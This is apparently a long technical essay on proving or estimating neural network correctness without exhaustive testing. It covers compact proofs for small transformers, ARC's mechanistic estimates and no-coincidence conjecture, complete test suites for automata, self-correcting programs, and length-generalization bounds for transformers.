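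| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations | Inputs without a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2^47, or 140 trillion | None (about 13,000 are wrong) |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2^25, or 34 million | About 790,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2^21, or 2 million | About 5 million |

The sub-cubic figure depends heavily on how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose one part of the network contributes 10 to the right answer when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average effect of a shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. Without this step, the bound falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent, and the proof needs about the same amount of computation.

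The reduction in computation is much larger for longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on average.

All these proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Gross and colleagues left the effect of rounding to future work, although they expect existing methods to handle it.

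### What the bound excludes

A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3 per cent means that the network gives wrong answers on at most about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. The percentage alone does not identify those inputs, so any given input could be a counterexample. A search that finds no counterexample rules them out only among the inputs it tried. If it tried a million different inputs, it is still logically possible that the network is wrong on all the other 15.8 million.

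If the million inputs were random, the rule of three would put the number of errors below about 50 with 95 per cent confidence, a far tighter limit than the proof's 790,000. But the proof's limit doesn't depend on a confidence level or on how anyone chose the inputs.

The computation behind the percentage works through groups of inputs, so it also shows which groups are safe. Gross and colleagues point out that this lets us bound the accuracy for any distribution of inputs, not only the uniform one. We could also run the network on just the 790,000 inputs without a guarantee. At a million inputs a second, this would take less than a second, and the result would be as complete as an exhaustive check. This would not work with 20 numbers, because about 10^35 inputs would be without a guarantee.

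A low bound is not evidence that a network makes many errors. On average, the networks are wrong on only about 13,000 of the 790,000 inputs without a guarantee. Among sub-cubic proofs that replace the attention table with its main pattern, the bound tended to be higher for networks whose tables fit the pattern more closely. A loose bound may therefore reflect the researchers' limited understanding of the network rather than poor performance.

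### Predicting the hardest inputs

The attention ratio of 3.4 suggests where to look for errors. The illustrative calculation below ignores position, the direct contribution of the last number, and everything in each row of scores except the copying.

If the input is one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets 3.44 times as much weight as each 39. The 40 has 53 per cent of the total weight and the 39s together have 47 per cent, so the network is right by a narrow margin. With three 38s instead, the 40 would have 80 per cent. The hardest inputs should therefore have a single largest number and three copies of the number just below it.

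The ratio is an average over all the numbers. Where the ratio is below 3, three copies of the runner-up would outweigh the largest number and the network would give the wrong answer. With five numbers, even the average ratio would be too low, because four copies of the runner-up would have a total weight of 4, against 3.44 for the largest number.

There are 252 inputs of this kind with four numbers (63 possible largest numbers in four positions), so a random test of 1,000 inputs has a 1.5 per cent chance of including one. Someone who knows the ratio can try all 252 immediately. The sub-cubic proof doesn't help with these inputs, because it counts inputs with a close runner-up as wrong without checking them.

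### Errors that compound

Later work applied compact proofs to small networks trained on other tasks, including modular addition (Chun Hei Yip and colleagues, 2024) and group operations (Wilson Wu and colleagues, 2025). A group operation is a rule for combining two elements, such as doing one rearrangement of a list after another. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues found that a more detailed explanation of the network gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

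The main obstacle for larger networks is that small uncertainties add up. An explanation of a network is usually approximate, and what it leaves out often looks like noise. A proof must cover the worst case, in which these leftovers combine as harmfully as possible, even if they mostly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues had this problem in their one-layer networks, where the table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. A simple approximation of the whole product has only a small error. But when they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

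Each additional layer makes the problem worse. If a layer can magnify an error by a factor of at most K, then

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error from the layer.

Suppose each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most K = 3 and adds an error of 0.01. The bound on the total error is then 0.01 after one layer, 0.04 after two, 0.13 after three and about 295 after ten. The actual error may still be tiny, because few errors point in the direction that a layer magnifies most.

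*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a proof of this form for a small language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model as a combination of features, ideally interpretable ones. Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand for one kind of network, whereas a crosscoder could in principle supply the explanation for any model. But the resulting bound for the whole language model is still vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing, and only bounds within a single layer of neurons are informative.

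One source of error is that several features usually affect the same neuron. On average, the largest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total effect. The researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlap, which raised this share to 60 per cent and left the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model's activity almost as accurate. In one layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The penalty makes the explanation simpler, but not yet accurate enough for a useful bound on the whole model.

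### Checking the explanation itself

Explanations of a network often rest on failed searches too. Researchers may propose a circuit, a subset of the network's parts thought to produce some behaviour, and accept it because its outputs nearly match the full network's on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaced the sample with a proof. It joined the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then had to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input within a small distance of some chosen images.

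They compared this method with ordinary sampling on four image tasks. Depending on the task, only 9.5 to 46.5 per cent of the circuits found by sampling stayed close to the full network throughout the region. All of the circuits found with the verifier did, and they were only slightly larger. However, finding each one took 3 to 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for sampling.

The proof covers only small regions around the chosen images, and it establishes only that the circuit agrees with the network there. If the network misclassifies an image, a perfectly faithful circuit will misclassify it too. The result does show that agreement on sampled inputs can be weak evidence for an explanation, even for inputs very close to them.

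### A ten-parameter network

Gross and colleagues suggest that giving up worst-case guarantees might solve the problem of compounding errors. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, is pursuing this idea by trying to produce mechanistic estimates of a network's accuracy, which are deduced from its weights rather than from sampled inputs. Unlike a proof, a mechanistic estimate may rely on the assumption that unexplained errors behave typically, so it can be wrong.

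Even a poor guess can be a mechanistic estimate. If a network has to choose among ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent without looking at the weights. The aim is to make a much more accurate estimate by using the network's structure.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks for practising this. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or weights. One group reads a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second largest. The smallest network ARC discusses has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it must output the position of the smaller one. ARC tests it on numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

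The network gives each position a score, and the sign of the difference between the scores determines its answer. For inputs x₀ and x₁, this difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive, and their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the input plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four of the regions, any difference between the coefficients pushes the result towards the right answer. In the other two, which contain the line x₀ = x₁, the coefficients must be equal for the network to be exactly right, but ARC found that they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

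This is enough to calculate the error rate. The difference tilts the network's boundary by half of 1/2,048, measured in radians, in each of the two regions. The network is wrong in the two thin wedges between its boundary and the correct line, which together cover an angle of 1/2,048 out of a full circle of 2π. All directions are equally likely for these inputs, so the error rate is

1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000.

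This is very close to the rate ARC measured.

The network would pass 1,000 random tests 93 per cent of the time, and it would take about 39,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an error. The weights show, without any tests, that the network fails when the two numbers have the same sign and are nearly equal, so either 1 followed by 1.0002 or the reverse should produce a wrong answer.

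The network has the right rule for comparing the numbers but applies it with slightly unequal coefficients, so its errors, though all of one kind, don't look like a gap in the rule. ARC could make the network always correct by setting all its weights by hand to +1 or −1 in the right pattern.

### How much of the accuracy is still surprising

A good estimate of one network's accuracy could be a lucky guess, so ARC also uses surprise accounting to measure how well it understands a network. ARC counts surprise in bits. A check that could equally well have gone either way adds one bit, and finding two numbers equal to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2^11 = 2,048. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the accuracy after these checks.

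For the ten-parameter network, ARC checked the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, which takes 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in the four harmless regions adds 4 bits, and accounting for their near equality in the other two regions adds 22. The total is about 40 bits, which leaves almost no surprise about the accuracy.

ARC calls this a full understanding if the total is at most the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. Nobody knows that number exactly, but 40 bits is plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The criterion rules out claiming to understand a large network by checking every region separately. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so the total surprise from those checks could far exceed the information in the weights.

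### Where the understanding runs out

The next network in ARC's account has 32 parameters and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking each region separately. The resulting estimate is about as efficient as random sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is 99.99 per cent accurate.

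ARC does not fully understand a network with 432 parameters that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. (The match with the cubic bound is a coincidence.) Its 16 hidden neurons store information as the network reads the sequence. One approximately records the largest number before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raised the maximum. After 3, 1 and 5, for example, their values are about 3 and 2.

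Three other neurons help track the largest number when one particular number is left out. This is useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the new maximum. ARC hand-built a network that uses this method for all ten positions, and it is right 99 per cent of the time. But that network needs 22 hidden neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to it. Most of the other 11 neurons have many connections, and ARC's approximation errors grow as it tries to explain more of these neurons.

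ARC can describe parts of the mechanism but can't deduce the accuracy from them. Estimating the accuracy by sampling is hard to beat, because the typical error with 10,000 random inputs is only about 0.2 percentage points. ARC said in January 2026 that matching sampling's efficiency for most of its larger networks would be a major research breakthrough, even though the largest has only 1,408 parameters.

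### Can deduction match sampling?

ARC nevertheless conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right explanation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this the matching sampling principle. It says that for every network design there is a mechanistic estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation not much larger than the network itself, such that the estimator

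(1) takes no longer than running the network on a given number of random inputs, up to a constant factor, and

(2) has an average squared error no larger than that of an estimate from those inputs.

An explanation could trivially satisfy this requirement by stating the network's average output. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts and requires the estimator to predict the average output over one part when the other is fixed at random. The fixed part can take far too many values for the explanation to list the average for each.

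The potential benefit is largest for rare failures. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10^-18, so seeing it once would take about 10^18 random inputs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately from about a million inputs and multiply the results. The calculation for an adder that fails on a full chain of carries worked the same way, by multiplying the probabilities for the ten columns.

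ARC also gives an example of how differently the two methods treat a clean test. Suppose a network takes n bits as input and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. It then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampling-based estimator puts the average at 1, because it treats the hundred inputs as representative. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation changes its estimate only for those hundred inputs, which gives an average of 100/2^n, because nothing in its explanation connects them to other inputs.

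This is stricter than ordinary reasoning from evidence, and in practice it would be a mistake to ignore a hundred random tests. ARC agrees that sampling is powerful, and believes that if the network does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why. Sampling gives us evidence that such an explanation exists but doesn't show what it is. We would need to know the explanation to predict where it stops applying.

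So far, the evidence for the principle comes from simple cases. In 2025, ARC reported an algorithm that matches sampling for certain geometric problems with random data, and another that seems to do so for networks with random weights, although the proof was unfinished. It also reported partial progress on two-layer networks with only one trained layer. Random weights lack the structure that training creates, so success with them is limited evidence about trained networks.

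### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's confidence that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who argues that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π, but mathematicians would be astonished if 11 per cent of the digits were 3s for no reason.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations on bits. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits and is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

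Property P would be extremely unlikely if the outputs were random. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can take any values. The output for each of them ends in n zeros with probability 2^-n. Treating the outputs as independent, the probability that this never happens is

(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n),

since 2^(2n) × 2^-n = 2^n. With n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and about 1,024 of them should give an output ending in ten zeros. The probability that none does is about 10^-445.

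Some circuits do have property P, but for a reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones. When n = 20, a random function has property P with probability about 2^-1,500,000, and there are fewer than 2^300,000 circuits of the size ARC proposes. If circuits behaved like random functions, we wouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by chance.

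The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the program accept, but for 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice does. The advice is meant to point out the structure that explains why the circuit has the property.

### What the conjecture would add to a failed search

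ARC chose property P partly because random testing can't detect it. With n = 100, a typical random circuit has about 10^30 counterexamples to the property, but they are so sparse that a million random inputs ending in 100 zeros have only about a 10^-24 chance of including one. A failed search of this kind is therefore almost no evidence that a circuit has the property. If the conjecture is true, finding advice that the program accepts would be much better evidence. All circuits with the property have such advice and at most 1 per cent of random circuits do, so the likelihood ratio is at least 100 in favour of a circuit with the property over a random one.

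Even if the program accepted the advice, that would not prove that there are no counterexamples. Some circuits have a structure that makes property P plausible without guaranteeing it. If a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the probability that it has the property is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. The program has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and it will probably also accept many that don't. A network with a gap is also very different from a random circuit, so the ratio of 100 doesn't apply to the comparison that usually matters.

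The conjecture also starts from the assumption that a circuit has no counterexamples, which a failed search does not prove. There must be some reason why an adder gets a million random sums right, but the reason may be that it has rules for every chain of carries except the longest. That reason would satisfy the no-coincidence principle even though the adder would still have counterexamples.

Even when there are no counterexamples, the explanation may not be a general algorithm. In its matching sampling principle, ARC allows explanations that are about as large as the network and impossible for people to understand. A long list of heuristics, shown to cover every case together, would qualify as an explanation.

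ARC reports that some researchers share its intuition and others don't. One reason for doubt is that the conjecture is close to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. The two would be equivalent if the program had to reject all circuits without property P, rather than 99 per cent of random ones. Roughly, NP = coNP means that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC's conjecture is much weaker, but its main support is still the intuition that coincidences have reasons.

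ARC also thinks that if the conjecture is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by sheer luck. The conjecture might also be true for an uninteresting reason, such as a checking program that never uses the circuit's structure. And it is only about whether the advice exists, whereas under a separate version of the matching sampling principle, an algorithm could find the explanation during training, with about as much compute as the training itself. Using explanations to check real networks requires something like this stronger claim, and ARC has not yet managed to find explanations this way for a trained network with 432 parameters.

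## Finite tests that guarantee correctness on every input

Correct answers on small inputs don't prove that a network is correct on larger ones without a further argument, such as one that limits which functions the network could be computing. For example, if a function is known to be a straight line, its values at two points determine all the others, because two different lines cross at most once. If it could be any curve, no finite number of points would determine the rest.

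Computer scientists have proved similar results for much richer classes of function. Some of these classes have a finite set of tests such that every wrong function in the class fails at least one.

### Machines with few states

Finite automata, which Weiss and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks, accept or reject strings. If two automata with m and n states differ on any string, they differ on some string of length at most m + n − 2. For two five-state automata, this limit is eight symbols. With two possible symbols, there are 2^9 − 1 = 511 strings of up to eight symbols, including the empty one, so 511 tests are enough to determine whether the automata agree on every string, however long.

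To see why, suppose we pool the states of both machines and sort them into two groups, accepting and rejecting. We then separate any states that give different results on some string of one symbol, then of two symbols, and so on. If going one symbol further separates no more states, longer strings won't either, because the first symbol of a longer string only leads to states in the same pool, whose groups have stopped changing. Each extra symbol therefore adds at least one group until the process stops. There are two groups at the start and at most m + n at the end, so the process stops after at most m + n − 2 symbols. If the two starting states are still in the same group at that point, the machines give the same result on every string.

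The limit on the number of states is essential. An automaton that accepts only the string of nine 1s needs eleven states, and on all 511 strings it gives the same answer as an automaton that rejects everything.

Engineers who test communication protocols and control software use a refined version of this idea. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) defines a test suite as m-complete if it detects every difference between the specification and any implementation with at most m states. Such a suite can be much smaller than the set of all short strings, because the tester knows the specification and can choose inputs that tell its states apart. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) gives an example of a three-state specification that outputs a number after each input. Five tests of three inputs each are enough to determine whether an implementation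 with at most three states matches it, and four of those tests are enough to prove that the implementation meets one requirement. The implementation in the example passes those four, so it meets the requirement, but it doesn't match the full specification because it outputs 1, 0, 1 instead of 1, 0, 0 on the fifth.

### Polynomials have no rare failures

A nonzero polynomial in one variable of degree d, meaning that its highest power is x^d, equals zero at no more than d points. If two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 points, their difference is zero at too many points to be nonzero, so they are the same polynomial. Four tests at different points are therefore enough to show that two cubics agree on every input.

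Polynomials in several variables can be zero at infinitely many points. For example, (x + y)² and x² + y² differ by 2xy, which is zero whenever x or y is zero. A tester who always set y to 0 would never notice the difference, but one who chose values at random soon would. If x and y are random whole numbers from 0 to 99, at least one is zero only 1.99 per cent of the time. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a general limit. If each variable takes a random value from a set of S numbers, a nonzero polynomial of degree d equals zero with probability at most d/S, which is 2/100 in this example. With a million possible values and a degree of 10, a single random test misses a difference with probability at most one in 100,000.

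If a polynomial of low degree is wrong anywhere, it is wrong almost everywhere on a large enough set of values. It therefore can't have a rare failure like that of an adder that fails only on a full chain of carries.

### Correcting a function that is almost linear

In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a test that assumes much less about the function. They call a function linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. For example, f(x) = 7x mod 113 is linear when addition is also modulo 113. The test picks x and y at random and checks the equation. If the equation fails for a share δ < 2/9 of all pairs, some linear function agrees with f on all but at most a share 2δ of inputs. If 3,000 random pairs all pass, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that δ is below 0.1 per cent, and therefore that f differs from some linear function on at most 0.2 per cent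 of inputs.

f may still be wrong on those inputs, but a second step can correct it. To find the right value at x, the tester chooses a random r and computes f(x + r) − f(r). Each of x + r and r is a random input, even if f fails at x. The result is therefore wrong with probability at most 0.4 per cent for every x, and a majority vote over several choices of r makes an error very unlikely. The tester still has to check that the linear function is the intended one, because a function that always outputs 0 also passes. Modulo 113, checking the corrected value at x = 1 is enough, since it determines all the others.

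A similar method works for multiplication. It could correct the networks of Price and colleagues, which failed on questions such as 2 × 2 when padded with zeros. Suppose a network is right on 99 per cent of random pairs of numbers below 10^100. For any x and y, choose random r and s and use the identity

xy = (x − r)(y − s) + (x − r)s + r(y − s) + rs,

keeping only the last 100 digits throughout. Each of the four products is a random question for the network, so all four are right at least 96 per cent of the time. A majority vote over nine attempts is wrong less than once in 80,000, even for 2 × 2. The program around the network only has to add and subtract.

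This method converts a low average error into a low probability of error on every input, however complex the network is. But the guarantee applies only to the corrected program, and the network alone still gets 2 × 2 wrong. The method also requires the network to be a fixed function, whose outputs don't depend on earlier inputs, and it requires a task in which the correct answer for any input can be computed from the answers for random inputs. For example, nobody knows how to find the best move in a Go position with a ring of stones from the best moves in random positions.

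### Five parameters and eight graphs

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a guarantee for neural networks themselves. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by edges of given lengths, and the task is to find the shortest distance from a source node to every other node.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source node to every other node in repeated steps. The source starts with distance 0, and every other node starts with a very large number that means "not reached yet". Each step replaces a node's distance with the smallest of its current distance and, for each neighbour, the neighbour's current distance plus the length of the edge between them. After k steps, each node has the length of the shortest path from the source with at most k edges.

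The simplest network that Nerem and colleagues consider has five parameters, u, v, w, b and c. It updates each node by the formula

new distance = σ(w · min σ(u · d + v · l + b) + c),

where d is a neighbour's current distance, l is the length of the edge, and the minimum is over the node's neighbours and itself. The function σ replaces negative numbers with 0. One setting that gives a Bellman–Ford step is u = v = w = 1 and b = c = 0. Another is u = v = 1/2, w = 2, b = 3 and c = −6.

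The training set has eight graphs. Four consist of a source and one other node, joined by an edge of length 2, 4, 6 or 8. After one step, the other node's distance should equal the length of the edge. The proof shows that a network that gives all the right answers must satisfy three equations.

(1) The other node has two candidates for the minimum, itself and the source. Its own candidate is the same in all four graphs. If the network used that candidate in two of them, it would give the same answer twice, but the correct answers all differ. So the network uses the source in at least three graphs.

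(2) The inner σ can turn a negative number into 0 in at most one of those three graphs, because two zeros would again give the same answer twice. So in at least two of the graphs, the new distance is wv · l + wb + c.

(3) This is a straight line in l, and it equals l at two points. So wv = 1 and wb + c = 0.

The other four graphs have a second edge of length 0 after the first. The node between the edges already has its correct distance (10, 12, 14 or 16), and the last node should receive the same value. The same argument gives wu = 1.

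Two cases remain to be ruled out. If w were negative, u would be negative too, and the minimum would always select the unreached node, which step (1) rules out. If b were negative, the source would get a new distance of c, which would be above 0 instead of the correct 0. Without these cases, the formula simplifies to the minimum of d + l, which is one step of Bellman–Ford. Every node in every graph uses the same five numbers, so the network is correct on graphs of any size, as long as the edge lengths are not negative and add up to less than the number that means "not reached yet".

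Real networks are never exactly right, so Nerem and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If every answer on the eight graphs is within ε/20 of the correct one, then on any graph, the network's answer for a correct distance D is between (1 − ε)D − ε and (1 + ε)D + ε. For example, if the errors on the eight graphs are below 0.0005, the answer for a correct distance of 100 is between 98.99 and 101.01.

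### Larger networks and the role of sparsity

Eight graphs could not determine a large network's behavior in this way. It might have extra neurons that are active only for edges longer than 1,000, and none of the eight graphs would reveal them. The main theorem of Nerem and colleagues excludes such neurons by adding a penalty to the training loss, which becomes the average error on a small set of graphs plus η times the number of nonzero parameters.

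The proof applies to networks with L layers, each containing two smaller networks of m layers, trained to carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford. An exact solution needs only mL + mK + K nonzero parameters, which is 10 if m, L and K are all 2. With fewer, the network would make large errors on certain training graphs. The loss includes a penalty of η for each nonzero parameter, so its lowest possible value is η(mL + mK + K). A network this sparse can only compute a chain of simple updates, and the training graphs determine the numbers in those updates. If η is small enough and the loss is within ε of the minimum, every answer on every graph is within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the correct one, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training graphs.

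The theorem can certify an actual network because the minimum loss is a known number. Anyone with the weights can count the nonzero parameters, measure the error on the training graphs and check whether the total loss is close enough to that minimum, regardless of how the network was trained.

Training can't easily minimise the number of parameters, so in their experiments Nerem and colleagues penalised the parameters' total size instead. They report that the resulting network met the theorem's conditions. Its error was 0.006 on 200 test graphs of up to 200 nodes, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty. When they ran each two-step network three times in a row on graphs with 1,000 nodes, the error was 0.004 with the penalty and 0.095 without it.

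The guarantee depends heavily on the network's design. The network is built to apply one rule at every node and take a minimum over neighbours, as Bellman–Ford does, so training only had to set the parameters. A network without this structure could fit the same graphs in many other ways.

### How long must the test inputs be?

The bound for automata raises a more general question. If we know only that a network computes the same function as some program of limited size, up to what input length must we check its answers?

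*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) calls this length the length complexity. The paper considers programs that read a string and answer yes or no. Only finitely many programs have size c or less, so they form finitely many pairs, and each pair that disagrees on some string has a shortest such string. The length complexity for size c is the length of the longest of these shortest strings. If the specification and the network's function both have programs of size c or less, and the network is correct on every string up to that length, then it is correct on all strings. For automata with c states, the length complexity is at most 2c − 2, which is the bound m + n − 2 with m = n = c.

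Chen and colleagues use length complexity mainly to study learning. A learner that always chooses the smallest program consistent with its examples succeeds once it has seen every string up to the length complexity. No learner is guaranteed to succeed if it has seen only shorter strings, because two different programs would still fit all the examples.

The length complexity is always finite, but it may be impossible to compute. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable upper bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two programs in the class agree on every input. Given a bound, one can decide agreement by running both programs on all strings up to that length and comparing the answers. Conversely, an algorithm that decides agreement can identify which pairs of programs of size c differ. For each of those pairs, one tries longer and longer strings until a difference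 appears. The length of the longest string needed for any pair is the bound.

Some classes have no such algorithm. One example is the context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings and can describe the nested structure of programming languages. If two grammars generate different sets of strings, some finite string is in one set but not the other, but no general method can calculate the length up to which strings must be checked to find it.

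### A programming language for transformers

Researchers study the same question for transformers using C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers can compute. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program can count how many symbols so far meet some condition. It can add and subtract these counts, compare the result with a constant, and combine these tests using "and", "or" and "not". For example, to check that brackets balance and never nest more than four deep, a program checks that the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is between 0 and 4 at every position and is 0 at the end. This program has depth two because it counts brackets at each position and then checks a condition over all the positions.

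Chen and colleagues bounded the length complexity of simple versions of the language. For a class of one-layer programs that compare the number of 1s with a share of the string's length, it grows at most with the square of the largest constant, T. Large constants can increase length complexity because they allow rules so similar that only long strings distinguish them. For example, "more than 98/99 of the symbols are 1s" and "more than 99/100 of the symbols are 1s" give the same answer on every string of fewer than 100 symbols. For a restricted class of two-layer programs, the bound is roughly T raised to a power proportional to the number of counts in the first layer.

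Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that the full language has no computable bound, even at depth two. They used the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

Yang and colleagues turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string spells out a solution. Each variable is a letter, and its value is the number of times the letter occurs. Addition is easy, because the program can check that the x's and y's together are as numerous as the z's. Multiplication takes a more careful pattern. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

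xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY.

The string has two x's, three y's and six z's. The capitals are separate letters that serve as markers. At every y, the program checks that the number of z's so far minus the number of Z's so far equals the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that there have been equally many z's and Z's. Together with rules about the order of the letters, these checks ensure that each block contains as many z's as there are x's.

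If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string, just like the program that always answers no. With a computable bound on the length complexity, we could decide whether the equation has a solution by running the program on all strings up to that length. No algorithm can decide this for every equation, so no computable bound exists.

Short tests can be very misleading. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y above 0 has x = 1,766,319,049. A program that encodes this equation has to count x² copies of a letter, so it rejects every string of fewer than 3 × 10^18 symbols but accepts a longer one.

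This result rules out a single method that calculates a sufficient test length for every program. It's still possible to prove that one particular program is correct, as in the argument for column addition. The result is also consistent with the two-layer bound of Chen and colleagues, which covers a restricted class of programs without constant terms such as the 4 in the bracket program. Yang and colleagues prove that this class can't express the bracket program.

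### Rounding makes the bound finite but enormous

Whether the result applies to a transformer depends on how the transformer rounds numbers. Attention can count by averaging over all positions in a string. Yang and colleagues show that transformers rounding to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention compute exactly what C-RASP programs compute. These transformers therefore have no computable bound either, even with two layers.

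Real hardware also rounds inside attention. When attention is spread equally over a million symbols, each position gets one millionth, and at some length the rounded share becomes zero. A transformer with this rounding can count only up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues show that such transformers are equivalent to programs in C-RASP+, a smaller language that can add counts but not subtract them. For these programs, a computable bound exists, and it is exponential in program size.

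They also show that no bound can be much better in the worst case. A program that accepts only a string of exactly n a's needs just enough space to write n in binary. With 20 binary digits, n can be a million, and the program rejects every shorter string.

Checking every string up to such a length is infeasible, since a two-letter alphabet gives about 2^1,000,000 strings of a million symbols. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) shows that far fewer strings are enough. The paper describes strings in a compressed form that records a repeated block once, with the number of repetitions in binary, so a million a's have a very short description. It proves that any two different C-RASP+ programs disagree on some string whose compressed length grows only polynomially with the size of the programs. The same is true of C-RASP programs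 of depth one.

The number of strings a learner needs therefore falls from doubly exponential to exponential in the program's size. For a program of size 20, ignoring constants, it falls from roughly 2^1,000,000 to roughly a million. The test strings may still be very long, but they are highly repetitive.

Zetzsche and colleagues use this to explain why transformers learn some tasks better than others. A program that checks whether a string has more than k a's only has to store k in binary, so the number of strings needed grows polynomially with k. A program that checks whether the number of a's is even and at most 2k has to list the permitted numbers separately, so its size is roughly proportional to k and the bound on the number of strings is exponential in k. They trained small transformers on both tasks with k up to 64 and tested them on strings up to three times as long as the training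 strings. The transformers did almost perfectly on the first task but failed on the second for moderate k.

The results fit the theory but don't confirm it. Zetzsche and colleagues have only an upper limit on the number of strings needed for the second task, so the true number could be smaller. The theory also assumes that the learner finds the smallest program consistent with its examples, and ordinary training may not do this.

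### Can anyone bound a trained network's complexity?

Apart from the method of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, all these guarantees combine tests with a limit on which functions the network could be computing. Without that limit, the tests only sample the network's behavior. The network's function must also fall exactly within the limit, because a function that equals the correct cubic everywhere except at one input will pass almost any set of four tests.

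Every network that runs on a computer has a limited number of internal states, but the limit implied by its memory size is usually too large to be useful. A recurrent network that stores 64 numbers of 16 bits each is a finite automaton with 2^1,024 possible states, so the bound m + n − 2 requires testing strings of up to about 10^308 symbols.

Assuming a smaller limit on the number of states makes the tests practical, but the assumption needs justification. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) says that testers who can't see inside a system typically have no sensible way to limit its number of states to a small m. The size of a complete test suite grows exponentially with the number of extra states it allows for. The standard example is a combination lock, a machine that behaves differently only after one particular sequence of inputs. With two possible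 inputs and a sequence 20 inputs long, a tester who knows nothing else may have to try about a million sequences. But the paper shows that some existing suites detect faults in much larger classes of machine than their designers intended.

Access to the weights makes it more realistic to justify a limit. For the sparse graph networks, the limit follows from counting parameters. Designers can also build the limit into the system, as Mohsenvand did with the arithmetic model that receives only three cells of a worksheet at a time.

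Even a partial understanding of the weights could reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose someone proved that the output of a ten-digit adder depends only on the ten column sums. Each sum lies between 0 and 18, so there are 19^10, or about 6 trillion, cases. At a million checks a second, testing one example of each would take 71 days, instead of the 3.2 million years needed for all 10^20 questions. The proof is the hard part. Experiments that alter a network's activity on a sample of questions can make such a claim plausible, but they too test only some of the inputs.

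Nobody has a useful limit of this kind for large language models. Yang and colleagues note that even transformers that are large enough to express the right solution, and that handle strings several times longer than those in training, eventually get worse as the strings grow. These networks evidently did not learn the short, exact program that the theory assumes, even though there is some evidence that small networks favour simple functions.

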